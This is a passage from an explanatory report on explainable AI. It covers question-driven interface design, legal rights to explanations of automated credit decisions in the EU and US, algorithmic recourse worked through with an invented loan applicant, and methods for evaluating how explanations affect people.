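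| Why this output? | A feature attribution such as LIME or SHAP, a rule that the case fits, or similar cases with the same output | Her debt ratio took 0.9 off the score and her missed payment took off 0.8 |
| Why not a different output? | A contrast with the expected output, or typical cases that received it | An approved colleague has less debt and no missed payments |
| How to be that (get a different output)? | A counterfactual, or a very similar case with the other output | Reduce the debt ratio to 21% |
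| How to still be this (keep the same output)? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the output | An approved applicant who scores 0.5 could let her debt ratio rise from 30% to 38% |
| What if an input changed? | A chart or control that shows the new output | With a debt ratio of 30%, she would score −0.5 |
| How well does it perform? | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each output, known weaknesses | How many borrowers with similar scores repaid |
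| What data did it learn from? | A description of the data's source, size and gaps | Which customers and years the loan records cover |
| What does the output mean? | A description of its scope and proper use | The score estimates repayment, not how much to lend |

The questions "why not" and "how to be that" can look alike, but Liao and Varshney explain that people ask "why not" when an output surprises them and "how to be that" when they want to change it. The applicant's colleague has a clean payment record, which helps explain why the two got different answers. But this doesn't show the applicant how to change hers, because she cannot undo a missed payment.

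In the 2020 interviews, designers often ranked "why" questions near the top and performance questions at the bottom. Many were reluctant to show accuracy figures, which laypeople find hard to interpret and can differ from the accuracy people experience in use. Users who asked about performance wanted to know the system's limits and whether it was good enough for a particular purpose.

Liao and colleagues collected these questions from designers rather than from users. The designers all worked for one company, mostly on tools for analysis and decision support. People affected by decisions may ask questions that the nine categories leave out, such as who will hear an appeal.

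### From questions to a tested interface

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-step process built around the question bank. The researchers tried it with a team developing software for a large hospital. The software used a neural network to predict patients' risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay.

To collect questions, the team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about how they currently judged risk and what an AI system might do for them, then asked what they would want to know about such a system. Each person gave between three and twelve questions, for a total of 54. The interviewers also asked why the clinicians wanted to know and what a good answer would look like, because people can ask the same question for different reasons. Some who asked why a patient was at risk wanted to choose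 the next step in the patient's care, while others wanted to check whether the prediction was reliable.

**Sorting the questions and setting priorities.** All nine clinicians asked why the system had made a prediction, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four asked about performance. The performance questions included which patients the model might work worse for, but nobody asked for a standard accuracy measure. The team summarised the clinicians' reasons for asking as five requirements, including help finding the most actionable next steps.

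The team ranked the categories by the number of questions in each. This is quick, but it can overlook rare but important questions. If the team had kept only the two most common categories, it would have dropped the clinicians' questions about where the model fails. The process also allows a team to vote on priorities, weighing each category's value to users against how feasible its questions are to answer.

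Designers and engineers worked together to match the questions to methods. To answer "why", they chose feature attribution, and reused code from an earlier project instead of adopting LIME or SHAP. To show how to reduce the risk, they chose an algorithm that finds which changes to the inputs would lower the predicted risk most. They also decided to show each prediction's uncertainty and facts about the training data.

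**Design, test and revise.** The first design listed the changes that would most reduce a patient's predicted risk, but these included past emergency visits, which nobody can undo. One clinician had already warned against impractical advice: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting features that nobody could change. The team then linked the remaining suggestions to medical resources, such as a vaccine order for pneumonia risk and support programmes for smokers. The algorithm could find changes that lowered the predicted risk, but only medical knowledge could show whether they would help the patient.

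Liao and colleagues kept the final system and the last round of user research confidential. Their account shows how the process can expose a design fault, but not whether clinicians made better decisions. They developed the process with 21 practitioners from one company. They suggest that teams that cannot reach users use the question bank as a checklist, though the team then has to guess which questions matter.

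### A loan officer's three questions

The same steps can be applied to the loan model. Suppose a loan officer sees the applicant's score and asks three questions. Why is it so low? Why did the model not approve her, when it approved her colleague on the same salary? And how reliable is the score for applicants like her? The designer might choose these answers:

| | Why? | Why not? | How reliable? |
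|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | The two largest contributions | The differences between the two applicants | What happened to past borrowers with similar figures |
| **Form** | One sentence | A side-by-side comparison | A count, such as "9 of 40 repaid" |
| **Timing** | With the score | When the officer selects a case to compare | With the score, before the officer decides |
| **Detail on request** | The full table of contributions | The calculation of both scores | How the lender chose the similar borrowers |
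| **Left out** | Log-odds and, at first, income | Anything the two applicants share | The model's overall accuracy |

A designer could answer "why" with "The score is low mainly because her debt ratio is 45% and she has missed a payment." The designer leaves out her income because it lowered the score by only 0.2. An officer might then wrongly assume that her income had helped, so the full table should be easy to open.

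For the "why not" question, suppose the colleague has the same income, a debt ratio of 25% and no missed payments, so scores 0.6. The debt ratio accounts for 1.2 of the 2.0 difference between the two scores, and the missed payment accounts for the other 0.8. The arbitrary reference values behind the original attribution cancel out when the officer subtracts one applicant's contributions from the other's.

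The third question is harder to answer, because the lender refuses people with such low scores and rarely learns whether they would have repaid. Suppose that before it adopted the model, it lent to 40 people with similar figures and nine repaid. That is 22.5%, close to the model's estimate of 20%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 38%. Even at 38%, default is more likely than repayment, so the uncertainty gives the officer no reason to overrule the model. The model's overall accuracy would be less informative, because the lender can measure it mainly on the people it approved.

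The designer also has to find out what the officer means by "like her". If the officer is thinking of other self-employed people, the lender can answer only if it recorded how borrowers earned their income.

### Choosing the form and the amount of detail

Dhar and colleagues divide explanations into four formats. Numbers are compact and precise, but readers need to be comfortable with statistics to use them. Charts and heatmaps are quick to read, though people may read too much into them. Text suits people without technical training, and language models can adapt it to different readers, but a fluent sentence may hide uncertainty. Interactive tools let people change an input and see what happens.

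Designers can combine explanation formats. For electronics inspectors, the EXPLAIN Project paired a heatmap of the image regions behind a prediction with a picture of a part that met the standard. The inspectors found the picture very helpful.

Too much information can distract people from forming a useful mental model, so Liao and Varshney recommend starting with a simple account and revealing more later or on request. This also suits people with little time. One designer in the 2020 interviews said doctors cared most about not having their workflow disrupted. But some people will never ask for more detail, so a warning that the model is unreliable for a particular case should be visible from the start.

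These formats belong to the "who, what and how" framework that Dhar and colleagues proposed in 2025. Where the question-driven process begins with what people ask, this framework begins with their role. The designer then narrows down the methods by asking:

- whether the explanation should cover one case or the whole model
- whether it should describe the model's behaviour or its internal workings
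- how much access the designer has to the model
- how much computation the method needs

The last two are practical limits that users' questions do not reveal. LIME, for example, may have to run the model hundreds of times to explain one output, which can cause a noticeable delay.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imagined model that predicts whether heart-failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They choose SHAP for the clinician and show the results in a bar chart, with a recent emergency admission first, followed by low sodium and high blood pressure. They had required the explanation to support action, yet nobody can undo an emergency admission. The hospital team found the same fault in its first design. The written summary also gives repeated readmissions as the third cause, while the chart gives high blood pressure. Testing the design with clinicians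 might have caught both problems. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the example serves the clinician and risks excluding the patient.

### When people do not understand the inputs

An explanation can answer the right question and still fail because the reader doesn't know what an input means. Telling an applicant that her debt ratio is too high won't help much if she doesn't know whether it includes her mortgage. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire that can identify such inputs before developers train a model.

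The researchers recruited 1,440 people from English-speaking countries. Each person rated three of nine inputs used in lending, medicine or hiring, such as debt, credit score and cancer stage. The researchers used half of the participants' answers to select the statements for the scale, and the other half to check that the statements still grouped the same way.

The final scale has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Most are about the input itself, such as "I know what this feature measures". The last three cover whether the input is important for the outcome, whether the model should use it, and whether its influence is fair.

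These last statements partly measure approval rather than understanding. Someone may understand how a postcode could predict default and still think it is unfair to use it. Designers should look at the two groups of statements separately, because a low overall score could mean either confusion or disapproval. The scale also measures how well people think they understand an input, which may differ from how well they actually understand it. It works only for data in tables, not images or free text.

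In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether these ratings could improve explanations. They trained models to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company and which people smoked. For each task, one model used the five most informative inputs, and another used the five most understandable inputs from a longer list of informative ones. They then turned each model's SHAP values into short texts.

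When people rated the texts one at a time, those based on understandable inputs scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. When people compared the texts side by side, they preferred those based on understandable inputs more often than chance would predict. Choosing these inputs reduced the models' accuracy only slightly. These results are modest evidence for the method, since a preference does not show that people understood the texts better. But changing the model's inputs has a clear advantage over leaving difficult ones out of the explanation, because the text then doesn't hide inputs that the model used.

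### An industrial example

The EXPLAIN Project used a similar process in factories and power plants. Its teams studied the work, framed people's needs as questions, built prototypes and tested them with users. The engineering company ABB and the German energy company LEAG designed one prototype, a dashboard that helps power-plant operators investigate unusual sensor readings.

Each part of the dashboard answers a question. A feature attribution shows where the anomaly comes from, and a counterfactual shows how the signal should have looked. The dashboard also shows whether something similar has happened before and which alarms are related to the anomaly.

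Operators rated the feature attribution most helpful because it could direct a colleague to the fault. Most found the counterfactual very helpful, since making the same comparison in their existing systems took a lot of manual work. They also valued past cases, especially with logbook entries that could suggest a solution. They wanted to open the dashboard only when they needed it, and they wanted the AI to raise alerts but leave the decisions to them. The designers added plain-language explanations after this evaluation, so the operators' ratings do not cover them.

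The results were more mixed for a dashboard that forecasts how a mineral-processing plant will behave. Some users did not understand the band that showed the forecast's uncertainty. They liked seeing strategies that had worked in the past, but seeing old trends laid over current data could confuse them. The results for both dashboards are users' opinions, so they don't show whether operators found faults faster or made better decisions.

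### Where the process can fail

People cannot always say what they need, particularly if they have never seen the kind of explanation that would help them. Only three of the user questions in the 2020 interviews were about counterfactuals or what would happen if an input changed. But when Liao and colleagues raised such questions, the designers could think of uses for them, and one thought the answers could help supply-chain managers compare plans. In the hospital study, the clinician with extensive experience of AI asked the most questions. Early prototypes can help less experienced people think of questions too.

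Giving people what they ask for may not help them, since they can be satisfied with an explanation that does not improve their decisions. Designers need to test whether people can do the task better as well as whether they like the interface.

Sometimes designers cannot answer people's questions with the available methods. One designer worked on a tool that predicted which clothes would sell. LIME could identify a "boot cut" as the reason an item would not sell, but it didn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold. The operators in the EXPLAIN Project thought in terms of causes, whereas feature attributions often reflect correlations. When the clinicians asked where the hospital model was less reliable, its engineers doubted that they could give a useful general answer, so they showed the uncertainty of each prediction instead. Clinicians can use this to see when a prediction for one patient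 is uncertain, but not to identify the groups for whom the model works badly.

A team that finds such a gap early can collect the missing data or choose a model that is easier to explain. The hospital team had less freedom because it chose a neural network for its accuracy before asking clinicians what they wanted to know.

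## What explanation are people owed when an AI decides about them?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, say that an explanation can help a person understand why a decision went against her, contest it, or learn what would have to change for a better result next time. One sentence rarely does all three. Suppose the invented lender tells its refused applicant only that a debt ratio of 21% would have secured the loan. She now has a target, but the lender has not told her about her missed payment. If the missed payment was her bank's mistake, she may pay off far more debt than she needs to, because nobody told her there was an error to correct.

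To contest a refusal, loan applicants need to know what data the lender used, how that data affected the decision, and who can overturn it. The law entitles them to some of this information, and how much depends on where they live.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Where the GDPR allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the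 question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation broke the law, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the decision, so CK sued again. The court's expert thought she should receive her own data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also thought she should receive a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could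 check the information.

The Court of Justice instead ruled that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this duty, and having a complicated model does not excuse a company from it. The court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to give CK a counterfactual, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but it did not say that every explanation must contain one.

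The court reasoned that CK had to be able to contest the decision, and that nobody can do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. By that standard, publishing the lender's formula would not satisfy the law, but a plain sentence about the debt ratio and the missed payment might. The words "actually applied" may also rule out post-hoc explanations that give reasons the model never used. But the judgment does not discuss post-hoc methods, so lenders have to guess how much approximation a court would accept.

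Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same rule applies to information about other people, such as the expert's list of scores. CK may therefore never be able to check the explanation herself, but an independent authority or court can. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

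These rights are weaker when a person takes part in the decision. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision is not fully automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice narrowed this exception by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rule would still apply if an officer signed off every score.

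### Article 86 of the AI Act

The *EU AI Act* goes further, because its Article 86 covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include judging whether someone is creditworthy, as the leasing-industry federation Leaseurope notes. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and a person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The refused applicant could therefore ask how the loan officer used her score, which a feature attribution would not show. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

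It is less clear whether she can use the article yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it applies from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that on 24 July the EU published an amendment delaying parts of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the general starting date stayed the same, but particular obligations moved. The main rules for Annex III systems, in the first three sections of Chapter III, now apply from 2 December 2027.

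Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not appear to cover it. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the delayed part of Chapter III. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027, and so owes no explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the lender's system is on that list. The GDPR gives her the firmer claim until a court decides.

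### What American lenders must tell people they refuse

In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, known as Regulation B, entitle refused applicants to the specific, principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender cannot simply say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards.

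*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, even if an applicant would not see why a factor matters. The lender must include every principal reason, though according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there too briefly.

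A letter reading "debt ratio; missed payments" would therefore probably be enough. It would help the applicant spot the bank's mistake, which the counterfactual about her debt ratio did not, but it wouldn't tell her how much debt to pay off. The explanation the European court suggested would tell her that but wouldn't help her spot the mistake, so an applicant would do best with both.

The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose people who only just passed average 45,000 in income, a 38% debt ratio and 0.1 missed payments, while all applicants average 45,000, 30% and 0.3.

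| Factor | Shortfall against people who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Debt ratio | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Missed payments | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The missed payment comes first in one list and the debt ratio in the other. Both lists accurately describe the same formula, and the commentary permits both methods. A lender that reported only one reason could lead the applicant either to check her records or to pay off debt, depending on which method it used, and she would not be told about that choice.

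A 2022 CFPB circular said that lenders could not use a model so complex that they were unable to give specific reasons. A second circular, from 2023, addressed lenders that ticked a reason on a sample form when it did not fit the case. It warned against reasons that were "overly broad, vague", as quoted by Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, and *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center, notes that the bureau did not question their content. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, and the official commentary still requires the actual reasons, so withdrawing the circulars did not create an exception for complex models.

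State laws are about to add to these duties. In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's broad 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as lending, jobs, housing and health care. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, an organisation must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the tool played. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data, and can have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool, and must look at the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the output. However, the person can demand correction only of their data, not of the score. An organisation may also withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it has done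 so, and no court or regulator automatically checks the claim, whereas one would in the EU.

The Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's detailed rules were still in draft in October. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations.

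California's narrower rules start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only systems that decide without real human involvement, and only businesses that are larger or handle a lot of personal data. Where the rules apply, people can learn how the system used their information to produce its output. In many cases, the business must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can change the decision.

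### Finding the easiest way to a better decision

None of these laws requires a lender to find the applicant's best route to approval. Computer scientists call such a route recourse, and treat the search for it as an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) ≥ 0 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's current data, a is a set of changes to it, and f is the model's score. A(x) is the set of changes she can actually make, and the cost represents how hard they are for her. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) showed how to solve the problem exactly for models that compute a weighted sum, as the lender's does.

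The applicant needs to gain 1.4 points. She cannot undo the missed payment, but she can change her income and her debt ratio. Each percentage point she takes off the debt ratio adds 0.06 points, and each extra thousand of income adds 0.04. If the two steps are equally hard and never get harder, the easiest approach is to lower only her debt ratio, by 1.4 / 0.06 = 23.3 percentage points, from 45% to about 21.7%. Raising her income would be easier only if taking a percentage point off the debt ratio were more than one and a half times as hard as earning another thousand.

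In practice, the last few points are often harder than the first. If difficulty is measured as the sum of the squared changes, the easiest solution combines the two. If she waits until the missed payment has left her record, or has it removed as an error, she needs to reduce her debt ratio by only ten points.

| Plan | Debt ratio | Income | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45% | 35,000 | 1 | −1.4 |
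| Cut debt only | 21.6% | 35,000 | 1 | just above 0 |
| Raise income only | 45% | 70,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Some of each | 28.8% | 45,800 | 1 | just above 0 |
| Cut debt once the record is clear | 35% | 35,000 | 0 | 0 |

The table gives 21.6% because a ratio of exactly 21.7% would leave her 0.002 short. If the debt ratio is her yearly debt payments divided by her income, she now pays 15,750 a year. She would have to cut that by about 8,200 in the second row, but by 3,500 in the last. Correcting one wrong entry would therefore more than halve the cut she has to make, which is a strong reason to show applicants their data before giving them advice.

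### When the advice goes wrong

The arithmetic depends on assumptions about the applicant's life that the lender may get wrong. The lender may not know, for example, that most of her debt is a mortgage she cannot reduce. If the lowest debt ratio she could reach were 30%, and she could not earn more, she would still score −0.5. An honest lender would then tell her that she had no recourse until the missed payment left her record.

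The plan to raise only her income has a different fault. It assumes that her debt ratio would stay at 45% when her income doubled, which would happen only if her debt payments doubled too. If those payments stay at 15,750, a higher income lowers the ratio, and she would qualify at about 49,900, some 20,000 less than the lender's advice implies. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out more generally that people need to know which actions would bring about the different inputs that a counterfactual describes. Working this out takes a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, which lenders rarely have. The debt ratio is an easy case because it is defined as debt payments divided by income, so the effect of a change in income can be calculated directly.

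Advice can also stop working when the lender changes its model. Suppose the applicant spends two years reducing her debt ratio to 21.6%, and meanwhile the lender retrains its model after a recession. If the starting value falls from 0.5 to 0.2, she scores about −0.3 and the lender refuses her again. To guard against a change of that size, she would have had to reach 16.7%. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes a method that looks for advice that would still work after such changes, but the applicant has to do more to follow it. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would move the risk to the lender, who controls the retraining.

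### What people on the receiving end consider fair

Researchers have mostly studied affected people by asking volunteers to imagine a decision. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) presented 267 participants with a loan scenario and varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. If these results hold outside the experiment, a lender cannot replace an appeal with a better explanation or an unseen human check. In their comments, participants wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances but also to treat everyone consistently, and no interface can remove that conflict.

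In *"There Is Not Enough Information"*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) also used automated loan decisions and randomly varied how much explanation participants saw. This affected whether participants thought they had been adequately informed. In their comments, participants asked for explanations that were consistent with one another, showed whether more of something helped or hurt, and recommended changes they could make. An American letter that lists only "length of residence" would not show whether a longer residence helped or hurt.

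The style of explanation seems to matter less. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments in which people judged how just algorithmic decisions were. Style made a difference mainly when the same person saw several styles and could compare them, whereas a real applicant normally sees only one. Some participants objected to any explanation based on generalising from other people, and better wording would not resolve that objection.

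Feeling fairly treated is also an unreliable guide to whether a model is fair. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an online experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than the amount by which learning that the algorithm was heavily biased against particular groups lowered their ratings. Nobody in any of these studies was denied a real loan, so the findings show what people expect of an explanation, but not whether real applicants won more appeals or later obtained credit.

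### One person's reason and evidence of a pattern

Even an accurate explanation of one refusal cannot show that a lender treats a group unfairly. Suppose the debt ratio predicts default less well for people who support relatives abroad, so the model refuses many who would have repaid. The lender could truthfully tell each of them that their debt ratio was too high. Discovering the problem would require comparing how often the model refuses reliable borrowers in different groups, and no applicant has that information.

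Applicants can pool their refusal letters, and a campaign group that collected several hundred might notice a suspicious reason or one bank's error recurring. But the letters don't show how a lender treated similar people it approved. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, found a similar limit in an experiment with more than 160 online workers who judged the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. Some styles of explanation were better at exposing unfairness across the whole model, and others at exposing unfairness in particular cases.

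The law does not easily close this gap. CK's expert wanted a list of other people's scores, which would have allowed some comparison. But he proposed it to check the explanation she had received, and the Court of Justice left a regulator or judge to decide on access to such data. In the United States, a new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to NCLC (2026), it asserts that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considers it unclear whether courts will agree. Claims against such practices remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq (2026) points out, so evidence of a pattern may help a mortgage applicant more than someone who wants a car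 loan.

Regulators are better placed than applicants to find such patterns, if the records exist. Colorado's law requires organisations to keep records that demonstrate their compliance for at least three years after a decision. The attorney general enforces the law and applicants cannot sue under it, so applicants who found a pattern would have to persuade the attorney general to act or find another law to sue under.

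## How is the effect of an explanation on people measured?

Measuring how an explanation affects people takes several kinds of evidence, and researchers in different disciplines collect different parts of it. For example, a lender can send every refused applicant a lawful explanation without knowing whether any of them understood it. It may also not know whether its loan officers make better decisions when they see the reasons for every score.

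### What each discipline contributes

Computer scientists can test faithfulness without recruiting participants. One common strategy, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), is to check explanations against a model that people can already read, such as a logistic regression. The invented lender's model is of this kind, so LIME would fail the test if it named income as the main reason for the refused applicant's score when income lowered the score least. Even if LIME passed, it might be wrong about a neural network.

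Researchers can also change an input that the explanation names and measure how much the output changes. Raising the applicant's income to the reference value of 40,000 adds 0.2 to her score, while lowering her debt ratio to the reference value of 30% adds 0.9. These figures depend on the reference values, as the original attribution did, so someone still has to choose the comparison even though the test needs no participants.

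Psychologists run controlled experiments in which they randomly assign people to see different explanations, so that they can attribute a difference in the results to the explanations rather than to the people. They also build scales, which are sets of statements that people rate, and check that the statements measure what they are supposed to. Researchers in human–computer interaction study how people use a system, including whether they open an explanation and what they do next.

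Social researchers interview people and watch them at work, which can reveal causes of their behaviour that nobody thought to test. The firewall analysts whom Ehsan studied avoided an accurate system because they would be blamed for its mistakes. A test of faithfulness could not have shown this, and an experiment with volunteers probably would not have either, because their jobs would not be at risk.

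### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the job | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers assess applications with and without explanations |
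| Human-grounded | Often laypeople | A simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the model's answer |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal measure that stands in for quality | A program counts how many inputs each explanation mentions |

Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it directly tests the system on its intended task. It also takes up experts' time, which is scarce. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people write. If an experienced officer's two-sentence note helped a colleague more than the feature attribution did, the lender would know that the system's explanations could still be improved.

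They suggest three kinds of experiment for human-grounded evaluation. Researchers can show people two explanations and have them choose the better one, as Rossberg and colleagues did with their texts about telecoms customers and smokers. Researchers can also have people predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. In the last two, the right answer is whatever the model would do, even if the model is wrong, so someone who correctly predicts that the lender will refuse a reliable borrower has understood the model.

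The value of a functionally grounded measure depends on the evidence that it reflects what people can do. Short explanations, for example, may seem easier to understand but can mislead people about what they leave out. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider these measures most suitable after experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation. They also accept the measures for methods that are not yet ready for such experiments, and where experiments would be unethical.

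The levels of evaluation were meant to inform one another. In principle, researchers could record how well each explanation method works for each real task, then look for features that make tasks alike. Time pressure might be one such feature, since a doctor at a bedside has seconds to read an explanation that a scientist could study for hours. If such patterns held, a cheap experiment could predict the result of an expensive one. But researchers would first need to run many expensive experiments, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes that these are rare in research on language processing.

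### From explanation to mental model to reliance

The three levels help researchers decide where to test an explanation, but researchers also have to decide what to measure. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a model of how an explanation takes effect. In this model, initial instruction gives a user a first mental model of the system, which explanations and experience then refine. A better mental model should help the user perform better and rely on the system appropriately. Each step is a hypothesis, so researchers need to measure each one to find out where an explanation fails.

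| Measure | Where the evidence comes from | Example for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Independent judges with a checklist | Is the explanation clear and precise? |
| Satisfaction | Users' ratings | Does the officer feel that she understands the model? |
| Understanding | Tests of the user's mental model | Can she predict the next score, and say when the model fails? |
| Task performance | The results of the work | How many of her decisions turn out to be right? |
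| Appropriate trust | Users' ratings and choices over time | Does she follow good scores and overrule bad ones? |

The goodness of an explanation can differ from users' satisfaction with it. Judges who did not create an explanation can rate its clarity without knowing who will use it, but a clear explanation may still leave out what a particular user needs. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, and built a scale to measure it. Users rate statements such as "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool.

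To check the scale, 35 people at a DARPA research meeting judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found one statement confusing because it was the only one where agreement meant dissatisfaction. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. People who rate such explanations poorly may still not notice when a fluent explanation misdescribes the model.

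Understanding is harder to measure because people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Researchers can ask them to think aloud while they work, draw a diagram of the system, find deliberate mistakes in an explanation, or explain the system in their own words. To show how the results can be scored, Hoffman and colleagues divided an expert's explanation of cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations between concepts and six statements. A researcher can then calculate what share of these a user's explanation contains.

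They recommend using more than one method, because the results can disagree. In one earlier experiment they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams did not make better predictions. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. So good performance doesn't prove that someone has a good mental model. They suggest studying the mental models of 10 to 12 people in depth. If these match performance, later studies can measure performance alone. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) found that few studies had examined mental models directly, and that some had relied on ratings of mental workload instead.

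Trust needs similar care, because more trust is not always better. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, count justified mistrust as a good result of an explanation. If the loan model underestimates self-employed people, an officer who learns this should put less trust in its scores for them. Mueller and colleagues also describe experiments by Alam with a simulated medical diagnosis system, in which explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, such as when the system was making errors. A questionnaire at the end of a session could miss such an effect, and Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly.

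Somebody has to decide what result is good enough for each use, because none of these measures determines it. Hoffman and colleagues regard that decision as a matter of policy. They point out that a 90% success rate might be worrying for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist condition, but miraculous for a spinal surgeon.

### How DARPA tested explanations

DARPA used this model in a four-year research programme that began in 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, which included Hoffman, studied the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the plan. David Gunning, who created the programme, wanted to judge explanations by how they helped users, so the evaluation drew on the measures in the table. Teams could earn extra credit if users were able to find and correct a system's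 errors.

The plan compared four conditions:

- **Without explanation:** people use the new explainable system, but it shows them no explanations.
- **With explanation:** the same system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- **Partial explanation:** the system leaves out parts of its explanations, so that researchers can see which parts matter.
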